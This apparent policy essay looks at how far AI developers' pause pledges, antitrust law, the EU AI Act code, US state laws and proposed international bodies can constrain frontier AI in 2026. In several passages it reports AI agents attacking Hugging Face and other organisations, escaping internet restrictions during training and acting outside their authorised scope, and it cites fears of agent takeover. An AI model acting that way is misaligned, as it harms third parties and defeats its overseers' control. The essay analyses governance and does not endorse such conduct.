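Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, a change Semafor described in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In a June essay quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made its pledge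 in 2023. By 2026 its models were far more capable and valuable, so it had much more to lose from a pause.

The Seoul text only partly justifies these changes. It allows revisions as the science develops, but a competitor's lead has little to do with the science. It also makes no exception for competition in the promise to halt a model whose risks stay above the threshold. A clause about rivals does not break that promise until a company uses it to continue with such a model. Anthropic's change is the hardest to reconcile with the Seoul text because Anthropic dropped its pledge, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind added conditions. But companies set their own thresholds, and no body has the authority to rule on a breach.

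Meta's case matters most for judging what the Seoul summit achieved. Meta was one of only three companies that met the February 2025 deadline and had a framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release. If the summit prompted Meta's framework, the strongest part of that framework lasted about sixteen months at most.

A count of safety frameworks would not show most of this weakening. In December 2025, METR still recorded conditions for halting development and release at all four companies, months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their clauses about rivals. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The pledge to pause, the most expensive one to keep, became weaker over the same period.

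### How much weight the index can bear

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

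The institute has a strong position on the subject, having organised a 2023 open letter that asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, which may have contributed to their low grades.

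Other indicators cover participation in the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima reporting scheme. Because the overall grades partly measure participation, they can't show that participants behave better.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses can add the safeguards they need and outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair objection to comparing Mistral's built-in safeguards with those of a company that runs its models on its own servers. It is a weaker defence of having no safety framework, because a developer cannot recall published weights and so has to assess severe risks before release.

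The finding about pause pledges largely holds despite Mistral's objection and the institute's advocacy, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks, although deciding whether a company weakened its promise or abandoned it requires some judgement. The reviewers also identified a problem with who decides whether to pause. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which group at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. This leaves the decision to the people most exposed to competition.

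### A game with two developers

An invented example shows how competition undermines a pause pledge. Two developers have each promised to hold back a risky model. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3, because they avoid a dangerous race. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, the developer that kept it gets 0, and the outcome depends on how much the other gains by breaking it.

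| The developer's choice | Payoff if the rival holds | Payoff if the rival breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Break, when the advantage is small | 2 | 1 |
| Break, when the advantage is large | 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds. Holding is worth 3*p* on average. When the advantage is small, breaking is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so the developer does at least as well by holding when

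3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ ½

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer wants to keep its pledge as long as its rival probably will too. An international body could help without punishing anyone, by checking both companies and reporting what it found. If its reports raised a developer's estimate of *p*, the probability that its rival will keep its pledge, from 0.4 to 0.6, the developer would switch from breaking its own pledge to keeping it.

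When the advantage is large, breaking is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is always 1 more than holding, whatever the rival does, so better information makes no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma that states face over tariffs. The developer will hold only if the expected penalty for breaking is at least 1. If the body catches one violation in four, the penalty has to be at least 4.

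Even in the assurance game, promises are harder to keep when there are more competitors. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its promise, and that a single rival's release is enough to start the race. The chance that all five keep their promises is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Because this is below one half, the developer would break its promise, even though each rival is likely to keep its own. The absence of Google and Meta from the Paris Call could therefore weaken the promises of those that signed.

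It is hard to tell whether real developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead notes that the institute's 2023 letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures but that no developer paused. He thinks developers lacked confidence that others would follow, which fits the assurance game. But developers in a prisoner's dilemma would not have paused either.

### What led developers to pause in 2026

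Developers did hold back in 2026, without any guarantee that their rivals would do the same.

| When | Developer | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn from all users | An order from the US government |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
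| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and some riskier training for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations during badly configured tests |
| September | OpenAI | Most work in which its most capable models use tools | An agent's escape from internet restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

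OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) give the details of the August pauses. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed other development after the attack and paused work on Astra, its next model.

The Astra pause came closest to what a safety framework is supposed to produce. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks, and it stopped internal work that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level and began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The threshold caused a delay of weeks while OpenAI strengthened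 its safeguards.

The timing suggests that incidents prompted most of the other pauses. The UN's scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack in September, after the August pauses, so the brief cannot have caused them. The US government forced the June withdrawal, but there is no sign that it ordered the later pauses. It may still have influenced them indirectly, because every American developer had seen it take two leading models offline in one evening.

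The September training pause is harder to attribute. The Press Trust of India reported that it followed an agent's use of an outside chatbot on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Australia announced the breach of its Medicare portal at about the same time. OpenAI was therefore dealing with its own technical failure and with two angry governments, neither of which was acting for an international body.

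These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. They fit the game if an incident reduces what a company gains by carrying on. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so its payoff from breaking its pledge while its rival holds might fall from 4 to 2. If the rival held, holding would then be the better choice, with a payoff of 3.

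OpenAI gave up the most, because it shelved a planned product, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it also had a commercial reason to do so, since a model that ignores the limits its users set is a bad product. A harder test of a pause pledge would be a model that serves its customers well but endangers other people. Each company paused after its own failures, so it remains unknown whether a developer would pause because of an accident at a rival.

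### Offers to slow down if others do

After weakening their promises to pause alone, several developers offered to pause together. In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also said he would support a pause.

The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers carry many conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms, and no company promised to go first. The offers also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic acknowledged that a pause would need answers to all three questions to be credible. An international body could help, because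 a company is poorly placed to judge whether its competitors have met the conditions.

A developer's offer to pause if its rivals do is weak evidence that it would. In both versions of the game, a developer gains when its rival pauses, so it has reason to call for a joint pause even if it plans to keep developing. The offer would be more convincing if the developer agreed in advance to a penalty for breaking it, or let outsiders check its work before its rivals did the same.

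Senior employees of several AI developers signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan to pace frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sharply accelerated progress since the summer, and because agents in the Hugging Face attack had pursued goals nobody gave them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

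Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models would make an extra year or two of safety research valuable. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.
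3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

Under this plan, developers would keep training models but leave enough time to make each one safe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, backed the plan the same day. Musk's support was limited. He said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company following Musk's version could still use its most dangerous models internally, including to build better ones, the process that worried Amodei.

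Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown can protect a leader's position, so a leader's proposal for one deserves suspicion. But Anthropic also has the most sales to lose from a delay. Its motives are a reason against letting it write the terms, though they don't show whether the plan would reduce risk.

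Two months later, Amodei (2026) took a firmer position against pausing in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He favoured slowing down and proposed legislation that would include speed limits. He also said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

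That last promise resembles the original pause pledge, but it has no threshold and depends only on the company's own belief. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic would recognise such a moment and act on it. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined, including those in China. Amodei's answer matters for any international agreement, because verification could win his support if he objects only to being overtaken, but would not be enough if he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to delay.

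### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

Antitrust law might prevent developers from agreeing on a pause, even if they trusted one another. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Felstead thinks a court could place a joint pause in this category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

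He examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which failed safety tests trigger pauses. When a model shows a dangerous ability, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety standards. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit:

- **Voluntary pauses.** Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. There is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
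- **Separate contracts with a shared auditor.** The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.
- **A formal agreement to pause.** This carries the greatest risk because competitors directly promise one another to limit supply.

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm promises, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence in an antitrust case that competitors made an agreement. Under the original pledges and the Seoul text, each company was to follow its own thresholds whatever the others did. That is the legally safest kind of restraint, and developers moved away from it when they made their pause pledges conditional on their rivals' conduct.

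A safety justification might not help in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are neither their customers nor their competitors. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general can bring cases even if federal officials decide not to.

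The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed national class of paying customers. They claim that the executives' public replies to Amodei formed an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

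The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and public support for a general idea falls short of a plan to limit output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's August pauses look even safer legally, because each company paused after problems of its own and before the essay appeared. Even if the lawsuit fails, it gives executives a reason to be careful about discussing the speed of development with one another.

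Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. In the Los Angeles Times version of the same article, Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. Both may be right, because they could be talking about different kinds of cooperation. Telling a rival about a dangerous flaw is legally much easier than agreeing on when to release the next model.

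US officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for broad protection so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspected established companies of trying to keep out competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

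Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That precedent would cover warnings about a bypassed safeguard or a model's attempts to escape its restrictions, but it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight similarly finds only partial protection in existing laws on joint research.

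### What the White House Accord changed

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and release
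- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. Their home state has thus publicly encouraged them to talk about safety, which could ease their lawyers' concerns, but this encouragement does not give them a legal exemption. The accord's published terms also set no limit on the pace of development that companies could coordinate around. Ferguson's remarks soon afterwards suggest that the signing had not persuaded him that the companies needed special protection.

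The accord also does little to change the two-developer game. Each company's outside auditor reports to that company's board, so rivals may not learn whether the company is keeping its promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so the results would be hard to compare even if companies published them. The accord is voluntary, creates no new legal duties and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

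Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the government's wider message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer that slowed down on its own could expect no protection from its competitors and little credit from its home government.

The lists of signatories do show that a developer's home government influences what it signs. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris six weeks later, while Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing. Microsoft later signed the Paris Call. Neither text therefore covers all the main American developers. No Chinese developer signed either text, although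 the offers to pause depend on Chinese companies stopping too.

The legal question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow new capabilities needs special protection. Companies could get a more definite answer by submitting a specific plan to the Justice Department, which already reviews proposed collaborations in advance. An international body could help them prepare that plan by writing the tests that trigger a pause and appointing the auditor, so competitors would not have to negotiate those terms among themselves. American approval would still leave the companies exposed to private lawsuits and to competition law in other countries.

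## Turning international norms into law and market access

International bodies cannot pass laws, but governments can write these bodies' rules into national law, public purchasing terms or import conditions. Companies then comply to avoid paying fines or losing customers.

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi explain that governments often turn voluntary technical standards into legal obligations by citing them in legislation. The EU is doing this for AI. A company that follows the relevant European standards, many of them derived from international ones, will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions.

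Few companies adopt international AI standards without a law behind them. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, who reported low uptake, partly because industry groups and safety institutes publish competing guidance. In some industries a few large buyers can make their suppliers get certified, but general-purpose AI models go to customers in every sector, so no single buyer has that much influence. The interviews focused on standards for bias in language models, but standards for severe risks have the same problem, since their benefits go mostly to people who are not buying the product.

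### How aviation and banking rules reach companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets minimum safety standards for its 193 member states. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries accept one another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if they meet these standards. National authorities license and inspect airlines, and ICAO audits those authorities. If an audit finds a serious weakness, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern" about the country. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can stop that country's airlines from flying to their territory.

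A failed audit can restrict where a country's airlines fly, as happened to Thailand. In 2015 ICAO published a concern about the country after finding problems with how its authority certified airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. That December the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand, which barred its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and recertified its airlines. ICAO removed the concern in 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until 2025. Even careful Thai airlines faced these restrictions because of their government's failings, so they had good reason to want a stronger regulator.

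The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works in a similar way on money laundering, although its 40 recommendations are not a treaty. Teams from other countries evaluate a government's laws and how well it enforces them. Countries that have serious gaps but agree to fix them go on a "grey list" for closer monitoring. The most dangerous cases, such as North Korea, go on a "black list," and FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against those countries.

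Banks in other countries treat customers from a listed country as riskier, so payments become slower and more expensive. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. That gives the country's own banks a reason to press for better laws.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which collects case studies of these bodies, concludes that AI also needs industry standards, national regulation and international governance to work together. It notes that governments created ICAO at the end of the Second World War, when formal treaties were easier to agree. FATF was formed without a treaty, but it had the support of the largest financial centres. A safety warning or a grey-listing hurts most when it threatens access to large markets, above all the American one. The United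 States is both a very large market for AI and the home of most leading AI developers.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has the closest international counterpart to the published safety frameworks central to the Seoul commitments. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties.

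Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must write a framework that defines risk levels and specifies which are acceptable. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This closely resembles the Seoul promise to pause, and companies again draft their own criteria. But they must give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so a regulator sees more than under the Seoul text. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risks, so the public may see less.

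The code also sets reporting deadlines, which the Seoul commitments lacked. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. OpenAI took 29 days to warn Australia after recording the breach of the Medicare portal, although a report under the code would have gone to the AI Office rather than to Australia.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It had signed similar commitments at Seoul the year before, but those were not tied to a law and no regulator would enforce them. Meta must still comply with the Act, and companies that don't sign the code have to show their compliance in some other way.

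Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a signatory that ignores its own framework gives the Commission strong evidence that it has neglected its duties under the Act, which the Commission can punish.

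The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. People familiar with the matter said formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

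The case may depend on whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. The Act contains exemptions for research, and some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, a developer could test a dangerous model carelessly and face no penalty from the Commission unless that happened.

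The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the Commission would be in much the same position as the OECD, though it could fine a company it caught giving false information.

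### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project: "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

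The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of failing to do so at least three times. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under the law, promising to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replies that the older document does not cover loss of control.

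If the Midas Project is right, this is a plain breach of a written commitment and is easy to check. The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law, because a developer can write one document for the regulator and make its decisions under another. The more the two differ, the less outsiders can learn about the developer's conduct from the published one.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit mainly alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). SB 53, the state's AI safety law, did not cover the attack (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the law, called that omission a mistake.

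The lawsuit could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he challenges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also claims OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, prosecutors could use ordinary consumer law against a company that breaks a voluntary promise, perhaps including one made at a summit. Lawyers might then advise companies to make vaguer promises. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

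*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws inspired by SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law has the same general design, so it probably treats departures from a published framework the same way.

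The state legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws do not think those laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on developers to negotiate a joint plan for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that technology was likely to move faster than government.

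### Weakening a framework to avoid a fine

A law that requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover, such as thresholds and safeguards, but does not set the level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer that expects to break a promise can therefore remove it first. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This exposes it to criticism, but publicity did not stop several leading developers from weakening their pledges to pause.

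EU law is harder to avoid in this way because the duty to assess and reduce severe risks comes from the Act itself. If a signatory weakened its framework, it would have to explain the change to the AI Office, which can demand evidence and could still decide that the company's safeguards fell short of the Act. The protection this gives depends on whether the Commission challenges a major developer's judgement. It has not yet done so in a final decision.

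The size of the fine also matters. Suppose a developer has annual sales of $20 billion and its framework requires it to delay a new model by a month. If it lost a full month's sales, the delay would cost it about $1.67 billion. A $1 million fine is tiny by comparison, and even the maximum EU fine, 3 percent of turnover, would be only $600 million. In practice the company would lose much less, because it could keep selling older models and some customers would wait. The threat of losing the European market for more than a month would probably matter more than the fine.

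A few changes to the state laws would make this manoeuvre harder. Legislators could require companies to give advance notice before weakening their frameworks, and keep the old rules in force for models already in training. They could also set minimum conditions for halting a model, so that a company could not delete every condition from its framework. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that the attack changed the company's position more than any international meeting had.

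### Whether the Seoul summit led to these laws

The EU AI Act's legal duties for developers of the most capable models did not come from the Seoul summit. Negotiators had settled the Act's main terms, including its rules on those models, in December 2023. EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies signed the Seoul commitments. The summit could have influenced the code of practice based on those duties, which was written afterwards.

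Wiener had introduced an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. It would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols and to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and later signed the narrower SB 53. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and has government verify their claims, an approach Ziosi traces to the expert-written California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The laws in New York and Illinois followed California's.

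The Seoul text and these laws probably both draw on the companies' own early frameworks. The summit may still have made legislation easier, because once several more companies had published frameworks, the others could hardly claim that doing so was impractical. The summit preceded SB 53 and the code, but it is not clear that it caused either. Committee records or drafting papers that relied on the Seoul commitments would be better evidence of an effect.

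### How far the European market reaches

The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies outside the EU to follow its rules because they want to sell there. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that cite the AI Act in their public disclosures, 47 percent are headquartered outside the EU.

That share comes from a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cited the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which roughly 96, or 3 percent of the sample, are based outside the EU. Some of these also sell in the EU, so the Act binds them and they are not following it voluntarily. Citing a law is also easier than changing a product, and across all regions only about one company in eight had a policy requiring a person to review individual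 AI decisions.

Leading developers have more reason to comply than most companies in the sample, because Europe is a valuable market for them. According to the analysis, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI adopted parts of the EU's code to keep access to that market. How much a developer will accept depends on what it would lose by leaving. Suppose it earns 100 a year worldwide, 20 of it in countries that require a safety certificate. It would meet a rule costing up to 20 rather than leave. But if it could still earn 15 there by selling an older model, holding back the new one would cost only 5, so it would accept only rules that cost less than that.

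In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation there. Market access therefore works best for enforcing safety rules about things a company does once for the whole world, such as protecting a model's weights or testing it before release, and less well for rules a company can follow only in Europe.

### Proposals for stronger bodies

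*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible organisations. One would build scientific consensus, one would spread access to AI and one would run joint safety research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, is the closest to ICAO. It would set international safety standards, help governments put them into practice and perhaps monitor whether they did. Ho and colleagues think the main difficulties are keeping standards up to date with a fast-changing technology and giving governments a reason to join.

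*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to give governments a reason to adopt and enforce AI safety standards. Under its jurisdictional certification scheme, an international organisation would certify countries, not companies. Its inspectors would check whether a government had adopted the agreed standards and was enforcing them. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop those countries from buying AI chips and other specialised inputs.

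The international inspectors would examine regulators and leave companies' laboratories to national authorities, which makes the scheme less intrusive. It would also give developers a reason to lobby their governments for better oversight. If the United States failed its audit, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose customers abroad.

The scheme is unfair in the same way as aviation audits, since a careful developer would suffer for its government's failings. It would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell whether an American or a Kenyan model helped to design a machine part. The greatest difficulty is political, because refusing American AI would deprive other countries of products that their own companies use every day, whereas refusing flights from Thailand did them little harm.

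Canada has proposed a less ambitious body, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Such evaluations would go well beyond making recommendations and would require developers and their home states to grant access. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Solomon called the board urgent but would not say whether governments had agreed to create it.

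### The September call and the American refusal

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. They wanted companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

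The word "explore" does not commit anyone to building the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. A year earlier, public figures including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", as Semafor reported. In June 2026, OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown and supported an international organisation to coordinate one, according to Gizmodo.

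President Trump answered the next day at the UN General Assembly, saying the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His main reason was competition. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, WINS" and that he intended to keep America's lead over China. He also dismissed the warnings, comparing them to predictions that climate change would kill everyone within twelve years. He added that the United States would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

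The comparison with climate change is weak. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* notes that the 2018 UN report Trump had in mind never predicted that everyone would die. The argument about China is more serious, because a country that accepted limits alone could lose its lead. But it applies only to a body that leaves China out or cannot check China's conduct. A body that could verify compliance in both the United States and China would reduce the danger that worries Trump, if both countries let its inspectors in.

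American policy may change. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Congress cannot negotiate a treaty, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote. But Congress could pass a national law that matches an international standard if the president signed it or enough members voted to override his veto.

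### What a body could do without the United States

The countries behind the September call could start with their own markets. Several of them are EU members, whose rules already reach American developers. If Canada, Australia, Singapore and others set the same conditions for selling a model, a developer that withdrew from all these markets would lose more customers than one that withdrew only from Europe. They could also add the conditions to government contracts, which some countries could do without new laws. A shared body would write the test, and each national authority would decide whether a product had passed.

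Members could also agree on a single form and deadline for incident reports, and warn each other when a developer reported a breach. Xinhua reports that President Macron wants countries to be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". A joint testing centre would cost less than one in every country, and it could examine any model on sale to the public without special permission from Washington.

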